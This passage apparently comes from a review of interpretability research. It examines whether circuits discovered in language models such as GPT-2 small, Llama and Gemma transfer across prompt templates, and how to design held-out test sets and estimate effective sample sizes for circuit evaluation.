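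### Other search methods and circuit sizes

A circuit's score on another variant means little unless the circuit is faithful on its own. Rai and colleagues repeated the searches with plain EAP, and many of the resulting circuits fail this requirement. On IOI in GPT-2 small, six of the seven EAP circuits scored below 0.3 on their own variants. The three-person circuit scored −0.85 on its own prompts, which is far worse than an empty circuit. The filler circuit scored −0.18 on those prompts, so the shortfall rule would count it as transferring by a wide margin, although it explains nothing about them. Rai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from such scores. The EAP-IG circuits all scored above 0.3 on their own variants, with a median of 0.90.

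Edge activation patching gives a more useful comparison. It ablates every edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients, but it is so slow that Rai and colleagues used it only for IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuits scored between 0.87 and 1.06 on the wording they were found on. For the six pairs tested with both methods, the next table shows how far a circuit found on one wording fell short of the circuit found on the wording being tested. A negative number means that the circuit from the other wording scored higher.

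| Transfer | EAP-IG, there / back | Direct ablation, there / back |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA to BABA | 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.40 / −0.06 |
| Two-person to three-person | 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.29 / −0.01 |
| Two-person to letter | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| Two-person to filler | −0.05 / 0.18 | −0.03 / 0.00 |
| ABBA to passive | 0.03 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.26 |
| BABA to passive | −0.33 / 0.13 | 0.05 / −0.04 |

The first three rows have the same pattern under both methods. The ABBA circuit from direct ablation scored 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts, so its failure on BABA can't be explained by poor performance on ABBA. The letter circuits again fail in both directions. These are probably the most trustworthy IOI results.

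The results in the last three rows depend on the method used to find the circuit. With EAP-IG, circuits appear to transfer in only one direction for all three pairs. With direct ablation, they transfer both ways between two-person and filler prompts, probably both ways between BABA and passive prompts, and neither way between ABBA and passive prompts. Even the sequence completion results depend somewhat on the search method. With EAP in Llama, the circuit for the hardest variant fell 0.15 short on the easiest.

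The counts of 43, 86 and 7 also apply only to circuits with 5% of the edges. A circuit with every edge is the full model, so any shortfall must disappear by that size. At smaller sizes there is no uniform trend. The two-person circuit continues to score well below its own-prompt scores on some variants, but on others it scores as high or higher at certain sizes.

### Edge overlap and transfer

Researchers often compare circuits by edge overlap because it is quick, but overlap predicted transfer only weakly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would have an index of 0.026, so all these circuits share far more edges than expected by chance. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of only 0.58, so changing the variant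 often altered the edges little more than changing the sample did.

The index can also be misleading for individual pairs of circuits. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an index of 0.36, yet their scores matched to two decimal places on both kinds of prompt. The circuits for names and letters in the same model had a slightly higher index, 0.38, but each failed on the other's prompts.

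Within entity binding, the index and transfer are somewhat related. In Qwen, the index was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer generally weakened with distance. But circuits transferred in one direction between the first and eighth positions and in neither direction between the third and eighth, which had a higher index of 0.46.

### Finding a circuit again on reworded prompts

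Running a new search on reworded prompts tests whether the method picks the same edges again, while scoring the old circuit on those prompts tests whether its edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Several sets of edges can produce the same behaviour, so a new search may return a different circuit even though the old one still works. Two circuits can also share most of their edges but differ in a few that one of the wordings requires.

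In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used a position-aware version of EAP to find circuits on prompts that ask a language model to rate text from 1 to 5. To check that the circuits weren't tied to the exact wording, they repeated the search at two levels of paraphrase in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The lighter paraphrase rewords the instruction. The heavier one also renames the labels in front of the text, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

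The table gives the Jaccard index between the original and the new circuit at 200 edges. Nodes are the attention heads and MLPs that the edges connect.

| Model and judgement | Edges, reworded | Nodes, reworded | Edges, labels renamed too | Nodes, labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammaticality | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, similarity of two sentences | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
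| Qwen, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, grammaticality | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, similarity of two sentences | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

For comparison, Feldhus and colleagues report edge overlaps of 0.65 to 0.80 for circuits from two halves of the same data, and 0.24 to 0.49 for circuits from different judging tasks. They conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. That is fair for Qwen at 200 edges, but Gemma's overlaps of about 0.55 fall below the resampling range. The comparison also favors the paraphrases, because they used the full dataset, while each half had only half the data and so produced a noisier circuit.

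Renaming the labels changed the circuits more, especially small ones. For sentence similarity in Qwen, the edge overlap was only 0.18 at 50 edges, lower than the overlap between circuits for two different tasks. Such a small edit may have this effect because the labels mark where each piece of text begins, and a position-aware search could select edges that start or end at those tokens.

Node overlap was higher, which Feldhus and colleagues take as a sign that the model uses the same components even when the edges change. They report that it was above 0.45 in every case, but it was 0.385 for grammaticality in Gemma at 50 edges. High node overlap is also weak evidence, because circuits for unrelated tasks share many components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five other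 models. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, about the same as the node overlap after Feldhus and colleagues renamed the labels. Removing another task's circuit also hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit.

Low edge overlap can be just as uninformative. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build vectors that steer a model's output. On one of its two tasks, replacing the contrast prompts with unrelated web text cut the edge overlap to 0.07, but the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and had much the same effect. On the other task, which used multiple-choice questions, the method stopped working altogether with unrelated contrast prompts.

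None of these overlap figures measures how well the original circuit performs on the new prompts. The paraphrase figures from Méloux and colleagues don't either, because they also come from repeated searches.

### Re-testing an agreement circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed circuit on different sentences. The circuit handles subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and consists of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. They found it on prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are". Its parts are at the subject and the last token, wherever those fall in the sentence, so extra words don't automatically break it.

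They measured sufficiency by running the model on, for example, a sentence with a singular subject and replacing the circuit's activations with those from the plural version. Sufficiency is the share of the change from singular to plural verbs that this swap produces. The rest of the model keeps running normally, so a high score doesn't show that the circuit could do the task with everything else ablated.

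Sufficiency was 83% on the original kind of sentence and between 78% and 89% on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 80 natural examples from Wikipedia. Changing the subjects or verbs, adding adjectives or opening phrases, and lengthening the phrase before the verb all made little difference.

The circuit worked less well when an adverb came just before the verb. The model's preference for the original verb (a difference in log probability) started at 3.70 and would have reached −3.87 if the whole sentence had changed number. The swap lowered it only to 0.56, so sufficiency was (3.70 − 0.56) / (3.70 + 3.87), or about 42%, and on average the model still preferred the original verb. All the prompts in the discovery set ended in a noun phrase, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may be specific to predicting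 a verb right after one.

Moving activations between sentence types also gave results that depended on direction. Activations from the more complex sentences produced 85% to 93% of the change in the simplest sentences, but activations from the simplest sentences produced only 53% to 59% of the change in the more complex ones.

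## Is the search at fault, or does the model use different mechanisms?

When a circuit fails on a new template, the search may have identified a shared mechanism inaccurately, or the model may use different mechanisms for the two templates.

If the search is at fault, circuits from two samples of the same template should differ nearly as much as circuits from two templates, and a better search on the first template should return a circuit that also works on the second. If the model uses different mechanisms, circuits should differ much more between templates than within one, and even a better search on the first template should return a circuit that fails on the second. Both problems can also occur together, since the search can be noisy even when the model uses different mechanisms.

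### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues built a separate GPT-2 small circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in different templates, to avoid averaging over prompts. They scored the model's edges with CEAP on each prompt and chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of a perfect 1.

The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Comparing the full ranking of edges instead of the selected circuits produced the same groups. Noise is unlikely to explain the split, because it would also have separated prompts within a group.

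The two groups could arise even if the model has only one way of choosing a verb. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its number is already available where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", an attention head has to bring that information from much earlier in the sentence. The two prompts would need different edges even if the model represented singular and plural in the same way.

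Wu and colleagues tested the circuit from the senators prompt on the teachers prompt. The circuits found on the two prompts had 712 and 754 edges. Their Jaccard index was 0.126, which means they shared about 164 edges, roughly ten times as many as expected by chance. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave verbs of the correct number 0.120 more probability than verbs of the wrong number. This difference was 0.072 for the teachers circuit and −0.224 for the senators circuit.

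They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. But an empty circuit would score the same as the model does on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which needs the opposite verb form. They don't report that score, but it is probably negative too. The borrowed circuit clearly failed, though it may have done nothing useful rather than pushed the model the wrong way.

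They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI evidence from GPT-2 small is weaker because, even with 6,000 edges, the circuits were on average more than 0.2 away from perfect faithfulness, so we may learn little about the model from differences between them.

### Different signals into the same head

Franco and colleagues used a method that needs no corrupted prompts, so the choice of replacement values can't explain their results. Their method, ACC++, traces why an attention head attends from one token to another. Before normalisation, the attention score is a sum over paired directions:

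score(d, s) = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the attending token and the token it attends to. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strength σₖ come from the head's weights. The score is high when x_d has a large component along some uₖ and x_s has a large component along the matching vₖ.

A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes signals, starting with the most important, until the head no longer attends strongly to the token. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and ACC++ then repeats this for the heads that sent them.

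The dataset had 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. GPT-2 small's circuits split by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small clusters by wording, with little sign of grouping by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither feature separated the circuits cleanly. The prompts and the tracing method were the same for all three models, so this is good evidence that the differences come from the models.

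The following two prompts show what changes with name order in GPT-2 small:

| Order | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BABA | "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" | Kelly |
| ABBA | "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" | Justin |

At the final "to" in both cases, name mover head 9.9 attends to the answer and copies it. In the BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". The match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly" rather than "Jack".

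That signal would select the wrong name in the ABBA prompt, where the second item is "Daniel". Head 9.9 instead receives signals such as one for tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. The signal descriptions are uncertain, but the difference between the two orders doesn't depend on them. The combined signals at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity between the two orders, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, while those at the answer had a similarity near zero.

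This comparison uses one representative circuit for each order, so it can't show how much the signals vary within an order. Circuits from different clusters don't always use different procedures. In Pythia-160M, the representative circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" came from different clusters, but most of their strongest signal matches were between the same heads, with only the words changed.

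### One circuit from two tasks

Pooling can also hide real differences, as it did when Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition, one for entity binding, and one for an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
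|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, but its edges suggest that the model doesn't use a single mechanism for both. Of those edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The search had mostly combined parts of the two circuits, and a researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake the result for a single mechanism. Other task pairs, models and search methods gave similar results, with 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges coming from the single-task circuits.

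The circuits were all about the same size, and the mixed one contained only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%), which gives the two a Jaccard index of about 0.27. Both still scored 0.92 on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary for that score, or at least replaceable.

### Accurate circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for dissimilar circuits. They trained a mask to select edges in GPT-2 small that could do IOI with all the remaining edges set to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 (a Jaccard index of 0.041), and both gave the right name on every test prompt. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits found this way had Jaccard indices between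 0.05 and 0.11 and accuracies above 91%.

Even without the penalty, twenty IOI searches that differed only in their random starting point returned different circuits. Each circuit had about 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Among established methods, EAP also returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, and ACDC did so when it visited the heads within a layer in a different order.

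Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem about sums. If the model's preference for an answer is roughly the sum of many small contributions, many different subsets can give nearly the same total. For example, edges that contribute 1.0 and 0.5 give the same total as edges that contribute 0.9 and 0.6. A small difference in the total doesn't change the answer unless the model's preference was slight. The theorem assumes that contributions add up approximately linearly, which is more plausible for small changes to a model than for setting most of its edges to zero.

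The low overlap overstates how independent the two IOI circuits are. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained and the second circuit had perfect accuracy by itself. So either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it. The training may have encouraged this result, because it also rewarded circuits whose removal destroys performance.

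The 20 IOI circuits found with the overlap penalty all share a small core of 11 edges, which was over 90% accurate in isolation. Chen and colleagues then reduced this core to three edges that were still 86.7% accurate. These run from the input to the first MLP, from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

This three-edge circuit probably does the task differently from the full model. Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries and keys, so it should attend about equally to every token and lower each name's score once per mention. The repeated name's score would fall most, leaving the correct name ahead. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the correct name and lowers that name's score.

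The three edges aren't strictly necessary either. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, they found no good circuit for mixed IOI prompts, but found good ones for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently.

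Accuracy is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because it depends only on which of two names scores higher. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.064 when training rewarded only the right answer. When training required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.340. Part of the variety therefore comes from using the weaker requirement, although an index of 0.34 is still far from agreement.

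Given these results, low overlap between two templates' circuits doesn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms. Low overlap is informative only if the same method gives much higher overlap within a template, as it did for Wu and colleagues.

### Heads, edges and signals

Whether a model "reuses" a circuit depends on how finely a researcher describes it. Nainani and colleagues found that the model uses the same 26 heads when both names repeat, while Franco and colleagues found that a head can receive different signals when only the name order changes. These findings are compatible because the signals between heads can change even when the heads involved stay the same.

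Franco and colleagues compared their IOI circuits by heads and MLPs, then by edges, and finally by edges and the directions that carry the signals. The prompt groups became easier to separate at each step. They saw a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, with IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits for different languages shared components, and they grouped first by name order and then by language.

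The overlap between circuits depends on the level of description for unrelated tasks too. In one Gemma-2 model, Li and Subramani found identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic when they counted heads and MLPs. When they counted individual neurons, no two tasks had an index above 0.19 in any model, apart from two closely related sets of science questions.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) presents evidence of reuse across two styles of prompting. It identifies heads whose output represents the task, and on average, 73% of a task's heads of this kind were the same under both styles. These heads also produced the same outputs under both styles, but not for different types of task, so the evidence goes beyond the same heads being active.

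Two prompts can also share one stage of a mechanism and differ in another. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to judge the grammaticality of the same sentences in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no answer. Of the 17 heads they analysed, three were used for both formats, nine only for the rating, and five only for the yes-or-no answer. They interpret this as a shared judgement followed by separate steps for expressing it. A circuit found on the rating prompts could therefore fail on the yes-or-no prompts even if the model judges the sentences in the same way.

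### Tests that separate the two explanations

No single test settles the question, but several together can come close.

| Test | Expected if the search is at fault | Expected if the mechanisms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compare overlap between templates with overlap between samples of one template | about the same | clearly lower between templates |
| Find a new circuit on the second template | it also works on the first template | it works on the second template but fails on the first |
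| Repeat both searches with another method | the failure shrinks or disappears | the failure remains |
| Restore edges that the first circuit lacks | a few edges repair it, and they also matter on the first template | the edges that repair it do little on the first template |

The overlap test needs samples of the same size. One can judge an overlap such as 0.5 by comparing it with the overlap expected from random edges and with the overlap between different tasks, which Feldhus and colleagues also measured.

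A new circuit found on the second template helps answer this question only if it is faithful on that template. If no search finds a faithful circuit, the method may be unable to handle that template. Of the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, only seven failed in both directions. A failure in one direction is consistent with either a faulty search or different mechanisms.

The second method should differ substantially from the first. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their searches in two models with a different rule for passing importance backwards through the network, and again found the same core of components in the middle and late layers. That is reassuring, but both methods rely on gradients, so they could share the same errors. When Rai and colleagues switched to direct ablation, which doesn't use gradients, the pattern of transfer changed for about half of the IOI pairs they compared.

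Feldhus and colleagues provide a useful procedure for the restoring test. They start with every activation corrupted, restore the clean activations on the highest-ranked edges a few at a time, and measure how much of the model's behaviour returns. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer brought back nearly all of the behaviour, while restoring random edges brought back almost none. A researcher could instead start from a circuit that failed on a new template and add edges from the circuit found on that template.

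Adding the second template's edges would probably repair the circuit under either explanation, because Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit shows that edges from two mechanisms can work side by side. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher also has to ablate the added edges in the full model on the first template's prompts. If that has no effect, the first search correctly left them out. Backup components could hide an effect, so it is safer to ablate the edges both one at a time and as a group.

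The best-supported case of a model using different mechanisms is GPT-2 small's handling of name order. Franco and colleagues found the difference without using corrupted prompts, and the ABBA circuit still failed on BABA prompts when Rai and colleagues used direct ablation. However, the two mechanisms probably share many parts. For most other failed transfers, nobody has run enough of these tests to tell whether the mechanisms differ or the search is at fault.

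### Do sparse models use one circuit per task?

If ordinary models have different circuits for different templates, training might be able to merge them. Wu and colleagues tested this on weight-sparse models, which another team had trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Earlier work had found that such models have smaller circuits, possibly because they have too few connections to form a separate circuit for each template.

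These models were built for Python code, so Wu and colleagues used two coding tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to distinguish what can follow "else" from what can follow "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates, where each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

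| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The model with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million comes closest to the dense model in general performance. Its circuits overlapped less than the dense model's on one task and about equally on the other, so sparsity didn't merge them.

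Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose about as much. The sparsest models may be using the same components for many purposes rather than a single procedure for each task. Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

The circuits may also have been too large for a precise comparison. In all four models, average faithfulness was within 0.004 of a perfect 1, so many of the edges were probably unnecessary. Differences among those edges could hide a smaller core circuit that the templates share.

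### Do differences between circuits predict errors?

If the search alone caused the differences between circuits, there would be no obvious reason for them to match differences in what the model gets right. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared the two kinds of difference in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and ranked the model's edges by importance for each type. Circuit stability is the average similarity between such rankings.

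Sun found about five families, counting two types as equivalent when their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number were in different families, although order doesn't change a sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order. It was 70% when the first number had six digits and the second had two, and 47% when the lengths were swapped.

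The language model phi-1.5 had a similar weakness in logic. Parentheses don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but adding them lowered accuracy by 40% and changed the edge ranking. The ranking also changed for expressions with both "not" and "and", but there parentheses can change the answer, so a different ranking isn't always a bad sign.

These results make it more likely that some circuit differences are real, but they don't show that the differences cause the errors. Edge scores measure changes in the model's performance, so the edges could rank differently on a type of problem just because the model does badly on it. Sun also acknowledges that two different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

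### Should researchers still look for task circuits?

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can express a task in countless templates and different templates activate different circuits. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because countless templates could still activate only a few circuits, and their own subject-verb templates fell into just two groups. They also warn, more convincingly, that nobody can yet predict which circuit an unseen template will activate, so changing a known circuit may not have the intended effect on new prompts. They suggest trusting such a change more when the circuits for known templates are similar.

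Franco and colleagues propose studying a circuit for each prompt and then grouping similar circuits. They represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others in the group. This avoids assuming that a task has one mechanism, but we can't use one prompt's circuit to predict anything about other prompts until we know the groups. The groups may be hard to describe, since the circuits in Gemma-2 2B did not group cleanly by name order or wording.

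Wu and colleagues suggest a third option, which is to define a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Rai and colleagues similarly argue for circuits that each describe one mechanism. But it is hard to decide when two circuits count as the same. In Sun's experiment, a correlation threshold of 0.4 put all 64 types of addition in one family, while thresholds close to 1 put nearly every type in its own family. Rai and colleagues add that some groups of prompts may have no description that people can understand, and that it is unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group.

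## What does a held-out set protect against, and how should it be built?

A held-out set can reveal that a circuit depends on a feature of the prompts only if that feature differs between the discovery and held-out prompts. Many researchers shuffle a pool of templated prompts and set some aside for testing. This puts every template in both sets, so a circuit that works only on those templates will still score well.

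### What a random split tests

For Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues randomly drew 200 prompts for discovery, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing from an IOI dataset with 30 templates. If the templates are equally common, the chance that any of them is missing from the discovery set is about 3%. Names also overlap, since 200 prompts built from the original list of 100 names would include about 98 of them.

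A test prompt in such a split is mostly a new combination of familiar parts, which is enough to expose sampling noise. But a circuit that relied on something all 30 templates share would do equally well on 200 test prompts or on 36,084. Bhaskar and colleagues also used a version of IOI with a single template and 50 prompts per split, and that test set can't be used to check whether the circuit depends on the template's wording.

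### Choosing what is new in the test set

| New in the test set | Example for IOI | What a drop in the score can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | the same templates and names in new combinations | edges that the search kept by chance |
| Names, places and objects | no "necklace" in the discovery set | dependence on particular words |
| Whole templates | no "commuting to" in the discovery set | dependence on a template's fixed words or token positions |
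| Name order | discovery on BABA, testing on ABBA | a circuit that relies on where the answer stands, or a model that handles the orders differently |
| Sentence structure | passive sentences, three people, a second mention of the answer | a circuit that covers only part of the procedure, or a model that switches to another one |

Holding out words takes little effort and is worth doing for IOI, because some versions of the dataset have only eight objects and the circuit does badly on some of those objects.

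Holding out templates takes more care, because many of them are near copies of each other. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) lists both "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]" and "After the lunch, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]", followed by the same second sentence. Two other templates differ only in whether B decides to give "it" or "the [OBJECT]" to A. If one template of such a pair is in the discovery set and the other in the test set, the test is hardly harder than a random split. It makes more sense to group similar templates into families and keep each family entirely in one set.

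### Splits in published work

Mueller and colleagues gave each task in the MIB benchmark four splits. Researchers find circuits on the training split, tune their methods on the validation split, and check their progress on a public test split. The official ranking uses a private test split. Researchers upload their circuits without seeing its prompts.

For IOI, these splits do separate templates. Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups, and built each split from one group. This is much stricter than a random split, although you can't tell from a low score whether the new words or the new templates caused it.

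The other MIB tasks separate wording less strictly between splits. Each pair of numbers in the arithmetic data appears in six templates, such as "What is 13 plus 25?" and "13+25=", and the data description doesn't mention separating templates between splits. The science questions are new in each split, but all share the same layout, with four lettered options followed by "Answer:".

MIB scores each method at ten circuit sizes, so nobody has to use the test prompts to choose one. Bhaskar and colleagues also compared methods over a range of sizes. These comparisons are good for ranking search methods, but a researcher who wants to explain a behaviour eventually has to pick one circuit.

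Zhang and colleagues chose their circuits on a separate validation split. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, they took the smallest circuit they had tried with a validation faithfulness of at least 0.85 under resample ablation, then scored it on new test prompts. The EAP-IG circuit for IOI scored 0.905 under the same kind of ablation. Because the test prompts weren't used to choose the circuit, this score is a fair estimate of its faithfulness on new prompts from the same 15 templates, which appeared in both splits.

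Their Edge Pruning results also show a risk that testing on new prompts can't remove, which is that a circuit's score can depend on the ablation method. On the test prompts, these circuits scored 1.002 with resample ablation, an almost perfect match, but 1.486 with mean ablation.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used a similar 85% rule with fewer safeguards. They looked for the circuits four models use to predict whether a person or a thing should come next. All their prompts follow one template, "The [patient] was [verb] by the". A person is likely to follow "The victim was examined by the", while a thing is likely to follow "The victim was blinded by the". They used 500 pairs of prompts for discovery and about 3,800 to 4,200 for evaluation, depending on the model.

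The evaluation pairs were somewhat harder because they included cases where the model was right but not confident. Otherwise, the two groups were very similar. Punzo and colleagues had combined every noun in a set with every pair of suitable verbs, so the same nouns and verbs could easily appear in both groups. They recommend stricter splits that separate the words or the sets.

They then chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, but they don't describe a third group of prompts for making that choice. If they used the evaluation pairs to choose the circuit, those pairs are no longer an independent check of the 85%.

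### A design for the 15 IOI templates

Suppose a researcher has the 15 original IOI templates and wants to claim that a circuit explains how GPT-2 small does IOI in both name orders. The templates fall into nine families. Four are variations on "went to the [PLACE]", two are about an argument, two have the characters "working at" a place, and two have them getting an object there. The other five are different enough that each is its own family.

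The researcher assigns the families to the three splits at random. One possible outcome is this:

| Split | Families | Templates | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | "went to", "working at", "had a lot of fun", "thinking about going" | 8 | 800 |
| Validation | "got a [OBJECT]", "commuting to" | 3 | 600 |
| Test | the argument, "Friends [B] and [A] found", "The [PLACE] [B] and [A] went to had" | 4 | 800 |

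Each template contributes equally many ABBA and BABA prompts. The researcher also reserves some names, places and objects for testing.

The researcher runs the search on the discovery prompts to rank the edges, then uses the validation prompts to choose the circuit's size. A reasonable rule is to take the smallest size at which the circuit scores within 0.15 of a perfect 1 on every validation template, provided that all larger sizes tried do too. After that, the researcher fixes the edges, the type of ablation, the faithfulness formula, and the replacement prompt for each test prompt. The replacement prompts need to be fixed because changing them alone can make the same IOI circuit look far worse, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. Mueller and colleagues fixed them in advance for every MIB prompt.

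Only then does the researcher run the test, once. These invented scores show why it should keep the templates apart:

| Test template | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Argument, in one sentence | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Argument, in two sentences | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| "Friends [B] and [A] found" | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| "The [PLACE] [B] and [A] went to had" | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The mean is 0.835, which many researchers would accept, but the minimum is 0.41. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that the circuit misses more than half of the behaviour on one kind of sentence. ABBA scores are also lower throughout. If some scores are above 1, the researcher should report the score furthest from 1 instead of the minimum.

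The lowest of eight noisy scores tends to be too low, because noise probably pushed it down. Testing another 100 prompts of the same pattern would show whether 0.41 is typical. Searching for a circuit on that template, as in the transfer tests, would also help show whether any circuit of this size does well there.

Scoring a finished circuit takes little compute, so the researcher can also measure the effects of new words and new templates separately. This requires fresh prompts in four combinations: old templates with old words, old templates with new words, new templates with old words, and new templates with new words. If the score falls only when the templates are new, the new words aren't causing the drop.

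The discovery set includes both name orders, so this design can't test whether a circuit found on one order works on the other. Testing that would require a separate search on a single order. The test set is also too small to study the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gets about 0.9% of IOI prompts wrong, so 800 prompts would contain about seven errors.

With only four templates in the test set, the score depends heavily on which four they are. The researcher can repeat the search nine times, leaving out a different family each time, so that every template is used to test a circuit found without it. Each search may return a different circuit, so the scores measure how well the search procedure generalises rather than how good any one circuit is.

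### How much information is in 1,000 prompts?

Prompts from one template share most of their words, so if a circuit does badly on one of them, it will probably do badly on the others. A thousand prompts from 15 templates therefore contain less information about new wordings than a thousand prompts with nothing in common. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they use this formula:

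effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. If r is 0, every prompt counts in full. If r is 1, all prompts from a template get the same score, so each template counts as one prompt.

With 1,000 prompts and 15 templates, m is about 66.7. If r is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 65.7 × 0.3, or 20.7, and the effective number of prompts is about 48.

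| Prompts | Templates | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.3 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 0.3 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.05 | 233 |
| 36,084 | 30 | 0.3 | 100 |

Doubling the number of templates nearly doubles the effective number of prompts, while doubling the number of prompts barely changes it. The effective number can't exceed the number of templates divided by r, however many prompts there are. That limit is 50 for 15 templates and 100 for 30. The last row matches the size of Bhaskar and colleagues' test set. In the design above, the 800 prompts from the four test templates have an effective number of only about 13.

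The value r = 0.3 is an assumption. A researcher can estimate r by comparing how much scores vary between templates with how much they vary within one, but the estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of templates. Even the effective number is probably too high, because the formula treats the templates as a random sample of possible wordings, and often one person wrote them all.

None of this applies if the claim covers only the 15 templates. In that case the templates are not a sample from a larger set, so 1,000 independently drawn prompts count as 1,000 independent observations.

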